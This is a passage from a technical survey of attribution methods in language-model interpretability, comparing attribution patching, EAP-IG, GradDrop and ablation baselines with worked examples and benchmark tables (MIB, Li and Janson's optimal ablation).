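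They compared the correction with integrated gradients applied to one head at a time. This method moves the head from its original activation to its patched one and leaves the other heads' starting conditions unchanged. The tasks included factual recall and indirect object identification (IOI), the earlier task with Mary and John. The table shows top-5 errors as percentages.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients per head, ten steps |
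|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The five-step correction works very well for IOI on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches that are too large for a quadratic approximation. Taking more steps reverses this increase, but the error remains high.

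The errors of about 41% on Gemma-2-2B are puzzling. Integrated gradients along a path where only one head moves should converge to that head's exact patching effect, so adding steps should bring the error close to zero. But on Pythia-410M, going from 10 steps to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. This suggests that something besides curvature limits the accuracy, such as a mismatch between the change the researchers patched and the one they integrated along. Until someone finds the cause, small differences between methods on these tasks mean little.

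Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps of integrated gradients for each head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang put this at about 25 GPU-days per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction. But activation patching can measure every head's effect with only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Per-head integrated gradients is useful for checking other approximations, but it isn't needed to find a head's effect, since a single forward pass measures that exactly. The one-step correction has a clearer advantage when there are millions of units.

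Zhang and Wang describe a way to save time by computing a single product Hδ and using each component's entry to correct that component's score. These corrections include interactions with the other components. For h₁·h₂ with both units going from 1 to 0, the uncorrected estimate for h₁ is −1, which is the exact effect of ablating h₁ alone. The correction from the shared product adds ½, making the estimate −½. Excluding the interactions requires a separate product for each component.

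A researcher can also correct only the components that the reliability score flags. On GPT-2's IOI task, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. For neurons, scoring after the activation function still takes less computation than correcting scores taken before it. In Pythia-410M, it was also more accurate. Correction reduced the median error of scores taken before the function to 11.7%, while uncorrected scores taken after it had an error of about 4%. Correcting the scores taken after the function hardly helped.

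### Averaging over blended inputs

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections between components. An edge's score is the change in the sending component's activation multiplied by the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, replaces this gradient with an average over several blends of the original and altered prompts' token embeddings. Each blend moves all the units together, so a few runs are enough to score every edge.

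Applied to a hidden unit instead of an edge, the score is

[Hⱼ(x) − Hⱼ(x′)] × (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂G/∂Hⱼ

with the k-th gradient taken at the hidden activations H(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)). If m is 1, the only gradient comes from the original prompt and the method is ordinary attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the blends contain 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the original embeddings. For min(h, 1) with h = 2x, the five gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives a score of 0.8, reasonably close to the true effect of 1.

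EAP-IG takes gradients at the hidden activations that blended inputs produce. Despite its name, it doesn't apply integrated gradients to the hidden layer, which would mean taking gradients along a straight line between two activation vectors. Conductance uses the same activations as EAP-IG but weights each gradient by how fast the unit is changing at that point. EAP-IG weights the gradients equally, so its score is internal influence (the average gradient along the input line) times the unit's total change from its implied hidden baseline.

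EAP-IG scores therefore don't satisfy completeness in general. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, so a unit's conductance equals its EAP-IG score, in the limit of many steps, plus the covariance between its gradient and its rate of change along the path. The scores add up to the change in output only if these covariances sum to zero.

Two small networks show how inaccurate the scores can be. In each, x goes from 0 to 1, a single hidden unit H goes from 0 to 2, and the output is min(H, 1).

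| Hidden unit | Change in output | Conductance | Straight hidden path | EAP-IG, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes early: H = min(5x, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Changes late: H = max(5x − 3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

When the unit changes early, the output flattens at x = 0.2, so the remaining 80% of the gradients in the average are zero. Saturation can therefore make EAP-IG underrate a unit, even though the method was designed to correct for it. When the unit changes late, EAP-IG overrates it because the average includes many large gradients from before the unit began to change.

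Units that double back cause a different error. In the earlier network with H₁ = 4x(1 − x), H₂ = x and G = H₂ − 1.5·H₁·H₂, conductance gives H₁ all the credit, although H₁ returns to its starting value. EAP-IG correctly gives H₁ a score of 0. But the average gradient for H₂ is also 0, so neither unit gets credit even though the output rises by 1. Hanna and colleagues discuss completeness, but they use the word for circuits that leave out no important component.

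They tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, using six tasks. For each task they selected a circuit of high-scoring edges and replaced the activations on all the other edges with those from the altered prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is

(circuit − altered) / (original − altered)

where each term is the performance of the circuit or of the full model on one of the prompts. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model.

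EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. The difference was clearest on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP underestimated the importance of the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, the block of neurons in the first layer. On a task about capital cities, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every circuit size. On IOI, with the usual measure, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

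EAP-IG found these better circuits without accurately estimating individual effects. Its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of the full list of edges agreed less well with the true ranking. However, its scores had a higher linear correlation with the true effects, and it found more of the most important edges when Hanna and colleagues looked only at the top 50 or so. EAP-IG is thus a reasonable way to select important components, but its scores are poor measurements of the effect of removing one.

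The intermediate points also contributed surprisingly little. Averaging the gradients from only the original and altered prompts matched or beat EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. EAP-IG with two steps did worse than this average, perhaps because it takes gradients at the original prompt and halfway along the path, but not at the altered prompt. Hanna and colleagues found that three steps were enough for good circuits on the three tasks they checked, far fewer than integrated gradients usually needs. They suggest this may be because two similar prompts produce activations much closer together than those of a photograph and a black image. The two-gradient average is a sensible first method to try on a pair of similar prompts.

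### Methods whose cost grows with depth

Kramár and colleagues address cancelling effects with GradDrop, which runs one backward pass per layer. Each pass sets the gradient through one layer to zero, so that layer sends no gradient to earlier layers. GradDrop then sums the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. They compare the method to dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random, but GradDrop goes through the layers in order.

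The unit in the earlier example has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, which nearly cancel, so attribution patching estimates a total effect of 0.1 instead of 1. Suppose the network has three layers, the unit is in layer 1 and the indirect effect goes entirely through layer 2. The estimate is then 0 with layer 1 dropped, 10 with layer 2 dropped and 0.1 with layer 3 dropped, so the GradDrop score is (0 + 10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05.

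This score greatly overestimates the effect, but it moves the unit up the list of candidates for activation patching. It also has no sign, so it can't show whether the unit raised or lowered the output. The boost is smaller in deep networks. With 36 layers and the cancellation still confined to one, the score would be about 0.38.

GradDrop raised the scores of some of the most badly underrated neurons in Pythia-12B. But in many of the tests, its extra passes increased the total compute needed to find important components. It also helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts. GradDrop is worth the extra compute mainly when missing a single important component would be a serious problem.

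Zhang and Wang also tested AtP* and found that it reduced the error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. This is weak evidence about the original method, however, because they wrote their own version. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, and they list AtP* as using the same compute as attribution patching, although the original needs a backward pass per layer.

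Another approach interpolates the activations themselves, which takes more computation in deeper networks. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), at about the same time as EAP-IG. As Hanna and colleagues explain, the method blends a component's original and altered activations while the network otherwise runs on the original prompt. Components that work in parallel, such as the attention heads in one layer, can share a run, but different layers need separate runs because a blend in an early layer would change the activations that reach later ones.

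This method follows a straight path through the hidden activations of each group of parallel components, much like Captum's Layer Integrated Gradients. With enough steps, the unit scores within a group add up to the effect of patching the whole group, but not to the full difference in output between the two prompts, because the residual stream also carries signals that bypass the group. With five steps and one group per layer, the method needs 160 runs per prompt on a 32-layer model, while EAP-IG needs five.

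In Hanna and colleagues' comparison, the two methods produced about equally faithful circuits, so the extra runs brought no clear benefit. A shortcut in the software library AutoCircuit blends the activations of every layer in the same run. It did worse than EAP-IG on every task except IOI. Zhang and Wang describe EAP-IG as moving all the activations together in a straight line, which is closer to this shortcut than to Hanna and colleagues' method.

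### Blended inputs or blended activations?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, compared the two kinds of interpolation on a larger set of models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and the school science questions of the ARC dataset. Every prompt has a fixed altered version, so methods can't gain an advantage by choosing a convenient one, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

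A method first assigns a score to each component or edge. Mueller and colleagues use the scores to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measure the faithfulness f of each. Two metrics summarise the curve of f against k, the fraction of edges in the circuit:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit performs the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that hurt performance. If a circuit's faithfulness were 1.4 at every size, its CPR would be 1.4, which looks excellent, but its CMD would be 0.4, the same as if its faithfulness were 0.6. Mueller and colleagues therefore pick the edges with the highest scores for CPR and the edges with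 the largest absolute scores for CMD.

They also trained a small model to perform IOI with a circuit they knew in advance, and measured how well each method separated that circuit's edges from the model's other edges. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, on which random guessing scores 0.5. The averages in the table below cover the 11 combinations of model and task for which all three methods have results.

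| | EAP | Blended inputs (EAP-IG) | Blended activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CMD (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B on IOI | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CMD, Llama-3.1-8B on hard ARC questions | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average CPR (higher is better) | 0.93 | 1.56 | 1.30 |
| Known circuit, area under the ROC curve | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

On CMD, blending activations was better in four combinations, blending inputs was better in three, and four were ties. Blending inputs has the better average only because of Llama-3.1-8B's results on ARC. On CPR, blending inputs was better in nine of the 11 combinations. It also takes much less compute, which makes it the better default for finding circuits, although blending activations was better at recovering the known circuit.

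CMD gives little weight to small circuits, because half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 1% of the edges and everything above that would lose only about 0.01. Differences of a few hundredths could therefore reflect important differences between small circuits or unimportant ones between large circuits. Some results also transferred poorly to new questions. On the hard ARC questions, the CPR for blended inputs fell from 0.98 on the public test set to 0.31 on the private one.

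Exact activation patching didn't always give the best results either. On the model with the known circuit, its area under the ROC curve was 0.28, worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it was slow, which may explain part of the result. They also point out that it measures edges one at a time, while a circuit test replaces many together. The quality of a circuit therefore isn't a reliable measure of how accurately a method estimates single-edge effects.

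### Scores for individual neurons

MIB also tested scores for single neurons, which it defines as individual numbers in any hidden vector. Averaging gradients along a path gave a better CMD than using one gradient in 10 of the 11 combinations. For GPT-2 on IOI, CMD fell from 0.38 to 0.27. On the model with the known circuit, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.30 to 0.62. Neuron circuits still did worse than edge circuits on CMD, but the comparison is uneven because adding a neuron to a circuit counts as adding its share of all the outgoing edges.

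The highest-scoring neurons also differ greatly from one prompt to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied EAP-IG to 1,000 examples of each of six tasks and kept the top 10% of units on each example as its circuit. Among attention heads and MLP blocks, units that appeared in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, compared with 3.9% among neurons. RelP gave similar results, with 78.4% and 4.5%. The model may use different neurons on different prompts, or the scores may be noisy. On most of the tasks, removing the few neurons that did recur reduced accuracy much more than removing random neurons.

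The choice of correction also has a large effect. On the same example, EAP-IG and RelP scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so the two methods can't both be ranking the same patching effects accurately. For the same task, their circuits shared 23% of the components that appeared in either. By the same measure, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

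Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, drop the altered prompt and rank heads and MLP weight matrices using gradients with respect to the model's weights. They average these gradients over paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions that many prompts share. On 12 tasks, their rankings did about as well as or better than those of EAP and EAP-IG. This removes the need to choose a baseline prompt, but it doesn't fix saturation, because all the gradients come from unaltered prompts. A unit in a flat region on every paraphrase would still have a gradient near zero.

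## Setting the baseline in the hidden layer itself

A researcher can choose the hidden baseline directly, as a vector of activations h⁰ to compare with H(x), instead of using the one implied by a baseline input x′. Integrated gradients along the straight path from h⁰ to H(x) then gives scores that add up to G(H(x)) − G(h⁰). Attribution patching and ablation also work with h⁰, because they need only a replacement value. Conductance usually doesn't work with h⁰, because it needs a baseline input, and often no input produces h⁰.

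Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare six replacement values on the same language model.

| Replacement | How to compute it | What a score against it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | set the activation to 0 | the effect of the unit's whole activation |
| Mean | average the activation over a dataset | the effect of departing from the typical activation |
| Resampled | take the activation from a random input, and repeat | the effect of having this input's activation instead of another's |
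| Counterfactual | take the activation from a matched input | the effect of whatever differs between the two inputs |
| Counterfactual mean | average the activation over many matched inputs | the effect of departing from what is typical without the feature under study |
| Optimal constant | search for the constant that does the least damage | what the network loses if the unit can't vary with the input |

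### Which baselines cure saturation

The earlier saturated example, z = min(h, 1) with h = 2, has only one unit. Every complete method must therefore give h a score equal to the output at h = 2 minus the output at the baseline, whatever path the method follows.

| Baseline for h | Output at the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| A dataset mean of 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A counterfactual input with h = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
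| A counterfactual input that leaves h at 2 | 1 | 0 |

A new baseline fixes saturation only if it lies outside the flat region. With the mean as the baseline, the score stays at 0 however many integration steps are used, but that doesn't show that the unit is safe to delete.

A mean baseline is especially likely to understate the importance of a unit that is active on nearly every input. The unit's mean is close to its usual activation, so it gets almost no credit even if the network can't work without it.

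The massive activations described earlier are a real example. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest one averages about 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of only 141. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, zeroing the massive activations in one layer cut the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their means left accuracy at 68.94%.

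### When zero is a fair baseline

Zero is a suitable baseline for someone who wants to know what would happen if they deleted a unit. It requires no data and no extra run of the network.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made early use of a zero hidden baseline in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* to find neurons that help BERT complete factual statements. They raised a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and integrated the gradient of the correct answer's probability. Their formula changes one neuron at a time, so the score equals the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. BERT's neurons use a smooth relative of the ReLU that is close to zero when a neuron is off, so zero is a reasonable baseline. But a neuron that is active on almost every sentence can also score highly, even if it has nothing to do with the fact.

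Zero is easiest to defend as a baseline for the learned features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct an activation vector from a few active features. The autoencoders in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have about 16,000 features per layer, of which about 100 are active on a typical token. Any feature below its threshold is exactly zero, so zero is by far the most common value for the average feature.

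For other units, the later layers may never have received a zero during training. Li and Janson point out that dropout would change this, because a network that loses random units during training learns to treat a zero as a missing unit. But retraining would produce a different network from the one under study, and would encourage many units to perform the same function, which makes it harder to say which of them matter.

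The choice of token positions also matters. When Li and Janson zero a component of GPT-2, they leave the first position unchanged. Its activation is the same for every prompt, and attention heads may read from it when no other token stands out. GPT-2's massive activations are also at the starting token, so zeroing a component at every position could disturb them and give the component a large score for a reason unrelated to the task.

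### Means that no input produces

The usual argument for using the mean as a baseline is that it is the best single guess at a unit's activation. Li and Janson show that replacing the activation with its mean does the least damage of any constant if the output is linear in the activation, the loss is squared error, and the activation is independent of how the rest of the network uses it. In a highly nonlinear network, the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

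One problem with using the mean activations as the baseline is that the network may never produce them together. Suppose two hidden units stand for mutually exclusive cases, so their activations are (1, 0) on half of the inputs and (0, 1) on the other half. Let the output be G = h₁·h₂. The output is 0 on every input, but it is 0.25 at the mean activations, (0.5, 0.5).

Integrated gradients from the mean to (1, 0) gives these scores:

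| | Average gradient | Change in activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| h₂ | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Total | | | −0.25 |

Completeness holds because the output falls from 0.25 to 0 along the path. But the scores explain a change that doesn't occur between any two inputs. A simple precaution is to compare the output at the mean with the outputs on real inputs. In this example, 0.25 would stand out. An unusual output is a good reason to choose another baseline, though an ordinary one doesn't prove that the mean is a realistic state.

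The average also depends on which inputs go into it. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 on every prompt that asks for a person's name and 0 on all other prompts. If a researcher averages over the name prompts, the baseline is 3 and the unit scores zero on them. Researchers use a counterfactual mean to avoid this. They average over matched prompts that don't ask for a name, so the baseline is 0 and the score reflects the unit's whole activation. A counterfactual mean misleads when the matched prompts share the feature under study, and like an ordinary mean, it can be an impossible state.

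In language models, researchers usually average activations separately at each token position. Li and Janson, who average over 20,000 prompts, point out that if only one prompt is long enough to reach a position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation with the mean changes nothing. They avoid this by pooling the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

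### Activations from other inputs

Resampling replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random, instead of with an average activation. The score is averaged over several draws. Each replacement is a value that the unit actually takes.

Activations taken from real inputs can still form a combination that no input produces. In the example with two exclusive units, suppose the input gives (1, 0) and a researcher replaces only h₂ with its value from an input that gives (0, 1). The activations become (1, 1) and the output rises to 1. Replacing h₂ with its mean would have raised the output only to 0.5, and replacing it with zero would have left the output unchanged. Replacing both units together would give (0, 1), which a real input does produce, and an output of 0.

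Li and Janson argue that this problem is almost unavoidable inside a network. A neuron's activation is usually nearly predictable from the others in its layer, so almost any change to it creates a combination the network has never produced. They think a change should be judged by whether it gives the later layers misleading information.

A replacement value can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information that the network needed. Spoofing adds false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals.

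Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the sensible output is a probability of 0.5 for each label, which gives a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original output. Resampling instead replaces the component's activation with its activation on the other input, so the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. Resampling therefore overstates the effect of losing the information.

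The amount of spoofing depends on how varied the dataset is. In the Greater-Than task, a model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the prompts in the usual dataset share one sentence template, so an activation from a random prompt mostly fits the prompt it is inserted into. The IOI dataset has several templates, so a random replacement may come from a different part of a sentence. Li and Janson found that resampling did relatively little damage on Greater-Than and much more on IOI. A large resampled score on a varied dataset may therefore be due only to the two sentences having different structures.

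Counterfactual inputs reduce this mismatch by changing as few tokens as possible. For Greater-Than, the matched prompt changes the last two digits of the first year to "01", so almost any completion is acceptable. For IOI, Li and Janson keep the sentence but replace the names with random ones. The score then isolates the effect of the altered tokens much better.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with whichever constant does the least damage. Write F(x; a) for the network's output on input x when the unit's activation is fixed at a. The optimal constant is

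a* = argminₐ E[L(F(x; a), F(x))]

where L measures how far the altered output is from the original (KL divergence in most of their experiments) and the average E runs over the inputs of a task. The unit's importance is the loss that remains at a*.

Measuring what a network could achieve without a unit requires replacing the unit's activation with one that carries no information about the input. This rules out counterfactual activations, because they come from an input that resembles the original. Zero, the mean and a resampled activation all qualify. If one of these does more damage than another, the excess can't be due to the missing information, since they all remove it. Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing and therefore take the minimum damage.

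No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than a*. A random replacement's average loss is the average of the losses for the constants it can equal, and a* is the constant with the lowest loss.

To see the difference for the saturated unit, let the output be min(h, 1), with h = 2 on half of the inputs and 0.4 on the other half. The outputs are then 1 and 0.4. This example uses squared error instead of KL divergence to keep the arithmetic simple.

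| Replacement | Value | Score when h = 2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Resampled | 2 or 0.4 | 0.3 on average | 0.18 |
| Optimal | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The mean is in the flat region, so the unit scores zero at h = 2 even though its activation varies widely between inputs and the output depends on it. The optimal constant is halfway between the two outputs. If h never fell below 1, however, any constant of 1 or more would reproduce the output perfectly, and the unit's importance under optimal ablation would be zero. Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of the always-active unit, because it is designed to measure only whether the network needs the unit to vary.

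A real network has no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested all six replacements on GPT-2's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, using the IOI task. The table gives the average loss from ablating one component, how well each method's ranking of the components agrees with the counterfactual ranking, and the optimal loss as a share of each method's loss for the median component.

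| | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Optimal loss as a share | 11% | 33% | 18% | 32% | 100% | 89% |

For the median component, 89% of the damage from zeroing comes from zero being a bad constant, and 11% from losing the component's information. The optimal loss had to be lower than the zero, mean and resampled losses, so the direction of this result is not evidence for the method. But the size of the gap shows how much of a large zero-ablation score can come from the choice of zero.

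The rank correlations are better evidence that optimal ablation finds sensible components, but only if one already trusts counterfactuals on this task. Optimal and counterfactual losses are also less alike than one would expect from the 89% figure. The counterfactual loss is about eight times larger on average across components, so a few components must matter far more under counterfactual replacement. The counterfactual mean did no better than the ordinary mean, probably because the matched prompts use the same sentence templates.

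Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain. If a component normally carries precise information about the input, there may be no constant that is neutral for the later layers. The learned constants may also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally rely on. This second risk seems greater for whole circuits, where a researcher trains many constants together. For IOI, the best circuits with 1,000 edges had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, and 62% lower than under mean ablation. Li and Janson take this as a sign that small circuits explain more than earlier tests suggested, but part of the improvement could instead come from constants that improve the circuit's performance.

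Their experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL has a similar weakness. They hide the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", by altering its token embeddings, then restore the original outputs of a few layers and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. Restoring the best group of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2% when random noise hid the subject and 42.6% when a learned constant did. But they chose each constant to make the recovery as large as possible, which partly explains the higher peak. The fall in recovery from 7.0% to 1.7% in the less important middle layers is more convincing, because it happened even though the choice of constant favoured a high figure.

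### What matched inputs hide

Supporters of counterfactual activations value their realism. As Mueller and colleagues summarise the argument, a component only takes values it would have on some actual input, which isn't true of noise or a constant. But as the exclusive-units example shows, realistic values for single units can still form an unrealistic combination. Close matching makes such combinations less likely, because most of the surrounding activations hardly change.

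The main objection is that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, as Mueller and colleagues also say. For IOI, Li and Janson replace the names with random ones, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* swaps the two names already in the sentence. A unit that records only which two names occur has the same activation before and after a swap, so it scores zero, but it can score highly against random names. Although both experiments are called IOI, the one with random names measures how the model identifies the available names and selects one, while the swap measures only the selection.

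The same thing can happen unnoticed on harder tasks. For multiple-choice science questions, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds the counterfactual by reordering the answers so that the correct letter changes. A unit that represents the content of the right answer, before the model looks up its letter, can have the same activation for both orders. Such a unit gets no credit even though the model couldn't answer without it, so the scores describe how the model finds the letter more than how it works out which answer is correct.

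*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored the autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B, and only features whose activations differed between the two prompts could get a nonzero score. Each example had between 10,700 and 31,100 such features out of about 426,000. Most of the others were probably inactive on both prompts, which makes zero the right score for them. But a feature that was equally active on both would also score zero, so the ranking alone wouldn't distinguish it from the inactive ones.

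Li and Janson also object that good matched inputs exist mainly for artificial tasks. To study the word "not", a researcher might compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one place, so patching would put the activation for "a" at the position of "city". Misspelled words and reordered instructions cause the same problem. A researcher studying which components matter for grammar across ordinary text may have no suitable pairs.

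When the question is how two inputs differ, the comparison is meant to hide what they share, as in the earlier example with the Colosseum and the Louvre. But this is a problem for someone who wants to know everything the behaviour depends on, or who plans to remove the units that score zero.

### Counterfactual, mean and optimal values in MIB

Mueller and colleagues also compared three of the replacement values in MIB. They used edge attribution patching throughout, so only the replacement activation was meant to differ. The first three rows of the table give the circuit-model distance (lower is better), and the last gives the area under the ROC curve for the model with a known circuit (higher is better).

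| | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Known circuit | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual values beat means on all 11 combinations of model and task, with an average distance of 0.08 against 0.19. But Mueller and colleagues expected this result, because the benchmark also fills in the missing parts of each circuit with counterfactual activations. On the known circuit, where methods are scored on whether they picked the right edges, means do better. The differences there are small and come from one model, so they don't establish that means are better, but they suggest that much of the large advantage of counterfactual values on the other tasks comes from how the benchmark tests circuits.

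The comparison is also a weak test of optimal ablation. Li and Janson learn the constants and the circuit together, and say that edge attribution patching is incompatible with this approach because the best constants depend on which edges remain. Mueller and colleagues learned the constants first to save computation, then used them as ordinary replacement values.

### How much the choice changes the result

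Sometimes the replacement value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies attention heads that let a model learn "off-by-one" addition, in which every answer is one too high. Whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, means or outputs from a matched prompt, accuracy on the off-by-one answers fell to 0% and accuracy on the ordinary answers rose to 100%. The heads clearly matter, but because accuracy reached the limits of its scale, the experiment couldn't have detected whether some replacements had a stronger effect than others.

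*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removed each task's circuit from five models by replacing its activations with zeros, then with means over altered prompts, and measured the loss of accuracy each time. The losses under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits of neurons, depending on how the circuit was found. The baseline made a larger difference for neuron circuits found with RelP in the two Llama models. Removing these circuits did more damage than removing random neurons, and this excess fell from 0.48 and 0.49 of the original accuracy with zeros to 0.39 and 0.36 with means.

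The agreement is worse when researchers keep a small circuit and replace everything else. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found its circuits using activations from altered prompts. With mean activations instead, the circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 on Llama-3.2-1B. *Circuit Condensation* suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of edges replaced. This would also explain the high correlations in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, where most of each model was still running normally.

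No constant is reliably safer in such tests. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered published circuits to create many others of the same size, then looked for pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts. For Greater-Than, this happened in 53.4% of pairs of altered circuits when the score used zeros, 6.2% when it used means and 4.4% when it used activations from other prompts. For IOI, in pairs that included the published circuit, it happened in 33.9% with means and 3.9% with zeros. The test on new prompts also used activations from other prompts, which favours scores computed the same way but doesn't explain why means did better than zeros on one task and worse on the other.

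The replacement can also affect which units a search selects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the settings of several circuit-finding methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They highlight two Greater-Than circuits that overlapped by only 8.6% after a switch from means to patched activations, but that comparison also changed how they combined scores across prompts. When only the replacement changed, the overlap was 57%, and the circuits' sizes imply that all 16 edges of the patched circuit were among the 28 in the mean circuit. Changing the replacement seems to have affected the size of the circuit more than the ranking of its edges. Computing the means separately for each token position made a bigger difference, with an overlap of 30%.

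Some of this variation is unrelated to baselines. Méloux and colleagues found that even exact patching effects in GPT-2 small vary widely between prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found that repeated searches on prompts of the same kind gave different circuits that did the same job. Two circuits found with different replacement values may therefore differ partly by chance. To separate chance from the effect of the replacement, a researcher can repeat the search with the same replacement on resampled prompts and see how much the circuit changes.

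Using a counterfactual also requires choosing how different the second input should be. Méloux and colleagues altered inputs by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings, with strengths from 0.01 to 5. The set of important components changed as the noise grew, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. They recommend trying a range of alterations. This makes sense for saturated units in particular, since a small alteration may leave a unit in its flat region and a larger one may move it out.

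Comparing a unit's scores across several baselines also helps diagnose its role. If a unit scores high against a zero baseline but near zero against the mean, the network probably needs it at a nearly constant level. If it scores high against the mean but near zero against a counterfactual, it is probably responding to something that the two matched inputs share. The saturated unit in the first example, with a mean activation of 1.5 and a counterfactual activation of 0.4, scores near zero against the mean and high against the counterfactual.

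## Checking the scores against ablation

No dataset lists the true importance of each hidden unit, so researchers usually check whether the scores predict the effects of ablation. This test is useful, but its results depend on the replacement value, which is itself a baseline, and on how many units are replaced at a time, which in most experiments is only one.

Changing only the replacement value can change which method agrees best with the ablation results. In the earlier network with G = H₁ − H₂, an input of 1 gives hidden activations of (1.5, 0), and the baseline input of 0 gives (0.5, 1).

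| | H₁ | H₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when the unit is set to zero | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 1.5 | 0 |
| Drop in output when the unit is set to its implied baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1 | 1 |

Each method perfectly predicts the ablation that shares its baseline. A researcher who ablated only to zero would conclude that conductance is wrong about both units.

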